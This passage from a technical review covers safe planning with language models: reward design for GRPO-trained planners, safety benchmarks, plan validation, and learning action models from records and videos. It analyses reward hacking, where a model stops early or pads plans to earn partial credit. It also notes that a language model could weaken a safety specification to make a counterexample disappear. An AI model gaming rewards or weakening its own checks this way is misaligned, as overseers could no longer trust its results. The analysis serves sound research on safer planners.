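| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 0% | 62% | 74% | 2 → 0 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67% | 76% | 0 → 0 |

The two test sets differ, so the table does not show which method is better. In SLoSa, no model had more than two recorded safety violations at any stage, even before training. GRPO helped mainly by reducing broken preconditions, which fell from 30.5% to 22% of plans for the 14-billion-parameter model.

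Xu and colleagues also gave the SLoSa test to two much larger models without training them on it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 26.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 31%. Most failures occurred because the plans broke preconditions. No model could write out intermediate reasoning during the test, so the results probably understate what the large models can do.

Studies from 2025 also found that constraints make planning harder for language models. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) tested models including GPT-5 and o3 on tasks with automatically generated PDDL3 constraints, and performance fell as the number of constraints rose. In one task, three constraints, including one that a door stay locked, lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan et al., 2025) found that adding a one-sentence constraint roughly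 halved performance.

### Why a graded reward teaches more

With a pass-or-fail reward, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every plan fails, because no plan scores above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes four plans per group, all four fail in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of groups. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that the model also learns nothing when every answer is right.

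Both training methods therefore give partial credit to failed plans. They assign each type of failure an interval of rewards, and progress determines the position within it:

| Result | Reward in SafeGen-LLM | Reward in SLoSa | SLoSa reward for the truck plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal failure | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.17 |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.40 |
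| Precondition violation | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.77 |
| Format error | −1 | −1 | −1 |

SLoSa measures progress by the length of the remaining plan. If the shortest plan from the start to the goal has d actions and the shortest plan from the state where the failure occurred has r, progress is

φ = (d − r) / (d + r).

A plan whose interval runs from l to h then gets a reward of l + (h − l)(φ + 1)/2. For the truck, d is 2, because two sprints reach the goal. The plan "Drive, Drive" ends one sprint short of the goal, so r is 1, φ is 1/3 and the reward is −0.3 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17.

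Suppose a group consists of the truck's four failed plans. Their average reward is −0.58, so GRPO makes "Drive, Drive" more likely and "Fly" less likely, although no plan succeeded. But "Sprint, Sprint" also scores above the average, so the model becomes more likely to skip the inspection.

SafeGen-LLM ranks safety violations below precondition violations and would make "Sprint, Sprint" less likely in this group. Fan and colleagues argue that safety violations are more serious because they break rules that someone explicitly set. Xu and colleagues rank precondition violations lowest because plans that contain them can't be completed. SafeGen-LLM's order seems better suited to discouraging unsafe plans, but neither study compares the two orders with everything else equal.

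Neither study compares its graded reward with a pass-or-fail reward. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that rewards based only on the outcome stopped giving a useful signal within a few training steps. On maths problems, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found no clear benefit from adding scores for individual steps, and weighting these scores heavily seemed to make results worse.

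### How a model could exploit partial credit

Reward hacking means that a model raises its reward without doing better at the real task. In SLoSa, a plan that does very little but breaks no rule gets about −0.2, while a plan that breaks a precondition gets about −0.8. If a serious attempt either succeeds or breaks a precondition, its expected reward is higher than that of doing very little only when it succeeds more than a third of the time, so a model could earn more on harder problems by stopping early. The results show little sign of this. Goal failures rose only for Llama-8B, from 5.5% to 7.5%, a difference of four plans.

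The measure of remaining plan length also ignores the safety constraints. If the truck sprints once and stops, it has passed location 1 and can no longer be inspected. This plan still scores −0.17, because the truck is one sprint from the goal. A plan with a single Drive scores lower, at −0.20, although the truck could still complete the task correctly.

When a plan violates a safety constraint or precondition, SafeGen-LLM instead measures progress as the number of steps before the violation divided by the length of the planner's solution. Fan and colleagues chose this divisor because dividing by the length of the model's own plan would reward very short plans. But useless steps still count. If the truck could wait, a plan could have it wait three times, then attempt an impossible action, and still receive full credit for progress. SLoSa's measure avoids this problem because waiting doesn't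 bring the goal closer.

The reward intervals for precondition violations and goal failures overlap between −0.4 and −0.3, although Fan and colleagues claim that their intervals are strictly separated. The overlap can also create bad incentives, because a plan that violates a precondition late can score higher than a workable plan that achieves none of its goals.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 0 for a syntax error and −0.1 for a broken precondition, so unreadable text scores higher than a plan with one wrong action. Constraints missing from the task also make the reward unreliable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with a checker that checked only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer, so some wrong answers earned the same reward as correct ones.

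### New domains

Belcamino and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ten planning domains, using 40,000 examples for training and validation. After supervised training, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains. Neither this model nor a version trained with rewards from a validator solved any of the 500 problems from two domains absent from training.

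The failed plans mostly used correct syntax and rarely broke preconditions, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The study covers one small model and two new domains, so larger models or more varied training might do better. Its planning problems had no safety constraints. Still, it shows that a high success rate on new problems does not imply any success in new domains.

### Dangers that the task does not point out

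SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa state the rules a plan must obey. Zhang and colleagues instead test whether models avoid dangers they have to infer. Their benchmark, DESPITE, was published in April 2026 and has 12,279 tasks. Each task has a danger counter that starts at 0, and some actions raise it in certain states. The limit is also 0, so a single dangerous action makes a plan unsafe.

The model receives the facts that create the danger, but not the safety counter or the conditions that increase it. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but increases the counter, which the robot can avoid by putting the knife in a drawer and closing the drawer.

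Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to write a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were workable and dangerous for 28.3%. (The main text gives 28.7%, which seems to include the tasks without a workable plan.)

Zhang and colleagues also measure "safety intention" to compare how well models that plan badly avoid danger. A program carries out each plan, making each action's preconditions true before the action, and then checks whether the counter is still 0.

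| Model | Workable plans | Workable plans that are safe | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 14.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.5% | 38.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Across the 18 open models, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of 26.8 percentage points in workable plans but only 4.5 points in safety intention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better, not because they avoid danger better.

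The measure of safety intention may exaggerate this contrast. An empty plan never raises the danger counter, so it would get a perfect score. A weak model can therefore appear to avoid danger by leaving out actions the task requires. The share of workable plans that are safe rises from 14.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, although the smaller model wrote only about 77 workable plans.

Zhang and colleagues report that safety intention always matched the actual safety result for workable plans. This doesn't really test the measure, because a workable plan has no broken preconditions for the program to repair. They also inspected 50 sampled plans and found that human judgments always matched the measure, which is better evidence but covers few cases.

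Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 much more with planning than with safety. It raised the share of workable plans from 51.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention only from 46.4% to 56.9%. Even GPT-5, the safest model in the test, wrote safe plans for only 63.5% of tasks with social dangers, such as privacy violations, compared with 86.9% of those with physical dangers. All the models tested were available by November 2025, so the figures do not cover newer ones.

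### Checking each plan before use

A high success rate in testing does not prove that a language model will solve every similar problem. For example, SafeGen-LLM's version of Qwen3-14B solved all 50 nut-tightening problems, but its failure rate on similar problems could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

Users arguably don't have to trust the model, because a validator can check each plan before a robot carries it out. Checking a plan usually takes far less computation than finding one. Xu and colleagues combined their Llama-8B models with SafePilot, a program that sends the errors the validator finds back to the model and asks for a new plan, for up to three rounds. The fully trained model produced an accepted plan in 77.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the untrained one. The remaining 22.5% of cases ended without an accepted plan, which is safe only if the robot can do nothing without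 causing harm.

A plan that the validator accepts is safe only in the encoded task and from the given start state. "Drive, Sprint, Drive" passes the truck's validator because that version of the task assumes sprints always succeed. If one sprint in ten ended in a crash, a truck following this plan would crash on one trip in ten.

Plans that pass the check can also fail on a physical robot for reasons the encoding leaves out. In 30 block-stacking trials with a robot arm, the SLoSa model trained with GRPO wrote 19 plans that passed the check. Five of these failed in execution because the arm placed a block imprecisely or could not reach high enough.

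## Wrong, incomplete and learned encodings

Proofs, estimates and shields depend on the encoding as much as plan checks do, but an error in it affects some of them more than others, as three small changes to the truck's model show.

### Three errors in the truck's model

Suppose the encoding omits the fuel clause, so that only c = 1 counts as a failure. This doesn't matter for the usual start, with a full tank. But from (0, 3, 0), a prover would wrongly classify "always drive" as safe, and simulation would show no failures either. A shield that permits only the least risky action makes things worse. At (2, 1, 0), it computes a risk of 0 for Drive and 0.1 for Sprint, so it blocks Sprint and leaves only Drive, which empties the tank.

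A tester can notice this error by counting the runs that reach neither the goal nor a failure, which here is every run. The encoder can also search the model for states where no action applies and neither formula holds. The truck example has four such states, one for each position short of the goal.

If the encoder instead omits the operator for a failed sprint, sprints never crash in the model. The prover then classifies "sprint twice" as safe, simulation gives a failure probability near 0 instead of 0.19, and a shield permits every sprint. With a discount factor of 0.8, sprinting twice is worth 0.8 and driving is worth 0.512, so the agent learns the most dangerous policy. No penalty for failure can prevent this, because the agent never fails in training.

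More simulation cannot reveal the missing outcome, because the simulator uses the same operators. A series of 29 real sprints has a 95% chance of including a crash, and one crash would refute the model. A much rarer outcome could go unobserved for millions of sprints.

The third error is a crash probability of 0.01 where the true value is 0.1. This does not affect a worst-case proof, but it lowers the estimated probability of a crash in two sprints from 0.19 to about 0.02, and a probabilistic model checker computes the same wrong number. A shield that allows no risk still blocks every sprint when a safe action exists, but a shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 now permits sprints. A single crash does not refute this model, so a tester has to compare crash frequencies. In 100 sprints, the model predicts one crash on average, while the real truck will have about ten. If the model were right,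 ten or more crashes would occur in fewer than one in a million such series.

### Listing outcomes that may not happen

An encoder who is unsure what an action can do may list more outcomes than really occur. A safety proof stays valid under this over-approximation because the model still includes every real run, as it does when a prover groups states. Likewise, the start and failure formulas may cover too many states but not too few. The goal formula may cover too few states but not too many, because failures after the goal don't count.

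The drawback is that the prover may reject policies that are safe in reality. Suppose the encoder adds an outcome in which Drive burns a unit of fuel without moving the truck, in case the wheels spin. The truck may then run out of fuel anywhere on the road. The number of non-goal states from which a safe policy exists falls from ten to zero, the prover rejects "always drive", and a shield that allows no risk blocks every action. If the wheels never spin in practice, the added outcome has ruled out a safe policy.

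### Learning operators from recorded runs

A program can also derive the operators from records of real runs, which list the states and the actions between them. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider a planner that has only records of successful runs and is not allowed to experiment, because the consequences of a failed plan would be too serious. One example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and cannot replan.

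Their rule is conservative. The program keeps as a precondition every value that was present each time it saw the action, and as an effect every value that it saw the action change. To see how this works, suppose the truck's state also recorded its load, the time of day and the road surface, none of which affects driving. The program sees the truck drive from x = 0 to x = 1 three times, with fuel falling from 4 to 3:

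| Observation | Load | Time | Road | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Day | Dry | x = 0, f = 4, c = 0, full, day, dry |
| 2 | Full | Night | Dry | x = 0, f = 4, c = 0, full, dry |
| 3 | Full | Night | Wet | x = 0, f = 4, c = 0, full |

The learned effects, x = 1 and f = 3, are correct. The preconditions still include a full load because the program's observations include no drives with an empty truck.

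Stern and Juba prove that any plan made with the learned model also works in the true one. A true precondition held every time the action occurred, so the learned model always includes it. The learned model can miss an effect only if the action sets a variable to a value it already had in every observation. For example, if driving switches on the headlights but they were already on in every observation, the model misses this effect. But it also keeps "headlights on" as a precondition, so its prediction is still correct wherever the learned operator applies.

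The same argument applies to policies. If a mask restricts a policy to actions whose learned preconditions hold, the policy behaves identically in the model and in reality. A proof that the policy is safe in the model then also holds in reality, provided that the failure formula is correct and the mask is always applied.

What the method loses is completeness. An empty truck at the start has a valid plan, but the learned model contains none. Actions that no record contains are missing altogether. To limit this loss, Stern and Juba show that it is enough to have

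m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

recorded runs, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then solves a new task with probability at least 1 − ε. For the truck's 16 Drive operators and the six variables above, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 15,800 runs. The plans themselves are correct from the first record onwards, and further records only make fewer tasks look unsolvable.

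The bound assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that new tasks come from the same distribution. The method also assumes that the records show every variable and that each action has exactly one outcome. Sprint violates the last assumption. If the records include only successful trips, they contain no crashes, so the learned Sprint lacks the same outcome as the faulty model above.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) also uses records of actions that could not be executed, from which it learns a second, optimistic model alongside the conservative one. The optimistic model allows everything that the records do not rule out, so if it contains no plan, the task is unsolvable. The lack of a plan in the conservative model alone does not show this. Because the optimistic model includes every true transition, it is also the kind of over-approximation that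 a safety proof needs.

### Parameters, numbers and chance

The 2017 rule learns each of the 16 Drive operators separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) applies it to actions with parameters, so that observations of an action with one set of objects also apply to others. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends it to numbers. Its algorithm, N-SAM, assumes that a guard is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. The states that satisfy such a guard form a convex region, meaning that any point on a straight line between two of them also satisfies it. N-SAM therefore uses the smallest convex region around the states in which the action was observed as the guard, and fits the effects by linear regression.

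On a single trip from its start, the truck uses Drive at (x, f) = (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). N-SAM learns nothing about Drive from these points because they all lie on one line, and it needs at least three points that are not all on one line. An improved version, N-SAM*, would learn Drive with the extra precondition x + f = 4. If the data also include a truck driving from (3, 4), the region where the learned model allows Drive becomes a triangle containing exactly the ten states with x ≤ 3 and x + f ≥ 4.

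These are the states from which driving all the way is safe. The learned guard would forbid Drive at (2, 1, 0) because trips completed by driving never pass through that state, even though the program was given no information about running out of fuel. This protection is accidental, because a successful trip that drives twice from (0, 3, 0) and then sprints would add states with x + f = 3 to the region.

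Mordoch and colleagues tested both versions on ten domains. Neither ever allowed an action where it did not apply, but both were often far too strict. In one logistics domain, after two recorded runs, they allowed actions in at most 36% of the states where the actions apply. PlanMiner, a learner without guarantees, allowed them in all of these states. In a domain about moving farm workers, however, PlanMiner was wrong in 43% of the states where it allowed an action, and it failed to learn that a farm must have a worker before one can leave. The conservative learners' mistakes included a rule that a truck can drive only if it isn't empty, as in the table above.

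Some strictness is unavoidable. Mordoch and colleagues show that, for real-valued variables, no safe learner can be guaranteed to solve most tasks if guards may compare two variables, as in x ≤ y. The guarantee is possible if guards only limit single variables, as in the truck's x ≤ 3 and f ≥ 1.

For actions with random outcomes, Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, learn intervals that, with high probability, contain the true transition probabilities. A planner that uses these intervals is less exposed to the error of writing 0.01 instead of 0.1. Earlier work assumed that chance affects each variable independently, which is wrong for Sprint, where moving ahead and crashing cannot happen together. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop this assumption for actions with few possible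 outcomes, each of which may change any number of variables. Their algorithm needs polynomial time and data when the number of outcomes has a fixed limit.

### Encodings from robot videos

All these learners receive the list of variables in advance. *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also generates the predicates, using 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. A program selected key frames, and a vision-language model proposed the action between each pair of frames, with its preconditions and effects. A language model then revised the result. The collection has 3,137 operators and 2,875 predicates.

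Each draft went through two checks. In the first, a language model wrote five test problems, and a planner had to solve at least three. In the second, another language model looked for violations of common sense in the plan for the hardest solvable problem. With a single query and no revision, only 28% of the encodings from 40 test videos passed both checks.

For the main test, Ye and colleagues merged 40 of the small encodings into one with 61 operators and used it to plan 100 household and block-stacking tasks. The plans succeeded on 85% of the tasks, compared with 51% for a method in which a language model writes the plan directly as a program. People operated the robot by remote control, so the result doesn't measure the robot's ability to carry out the plans. Human experts made the final judgement of success.

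The experiment shows that learned operators can be useful, but the checks protect against errors much less well than the conservative rule does. A planner solves more problems when a precondition is missing, so the first check would accept an operator that lets a truck drive without fuel. The only safeguard against such an error is the language model's common sense. The encodings also have no numbers or probabilities, and Ye and colleagues leave both to future work.

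### A proposal for world models that can be verified

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents build and verify their own models while they learn. When an agent encounters something new, a language model would write a program, in a language such as PRISM, that describes how the environment behaves. A model checker would test the program against a specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The agent would then derive a policy, act, collect more data and repeat the process.

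This research agenda reports no experiments of its own. Delgrange cites earlier results for some of the parts, including learned models with a measurable error. He warns, however, that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may build up over the rounds.

Checking a program against a specification also does not show whether the program matches the world. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse, and its model predicts no collisions there because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use the shortcut. The proposed remedy is to estimate how reliable the model is in each region and to mark the shortcut as uncertified. The scheme depends on this estimate, and Delgrange notes that existing estimates often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, which an agent that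 keeps learning does not have.

### Who supplies the safety flag

Recorded transitions show what happened, but not which results are unacceptable. A learner can discover that a failed sprint sets c to 1, but someone has to decide that c = 1 is a failure. Stern and Juba use "safe" for a model whose plans can be carried out and reach their goals, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state on the way to its goal still counts as safe. Galesloot and colleagues built a shield from recorded data, but assumed the failure states were already known. Delgrange lets a user or a language model supply the specification.

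*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of robot actions, gives some idea of how well a language model might do this. GPT-5-mini judged whether actions were safe in a described environment, and it recognised 97.4% of the unsafe actions and 84% of the safe ones. At these rates, it would fail to flag 26 of every 1,000 dangerous actions and would unnecessarily flag 160 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Each missing flag has the same effect as the truck's missing fuel clause, since no later proof or shield will check for that danger.

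If a language model writes both the operators and the specification, it can remove a counterexample by weakening the specification instead of correcting the operators. In the warehouse example, the language model revises the specification when a corridor is blocked. A person could keep control of the failure formula, which is usually far shorter than the list of operators and easier to review. But the formula can only use variables in the encoding. If a program learns its predicates from videos in which nothing spills, it may have no predicate for a spill, and the person would have to add one along with the operators that set it.
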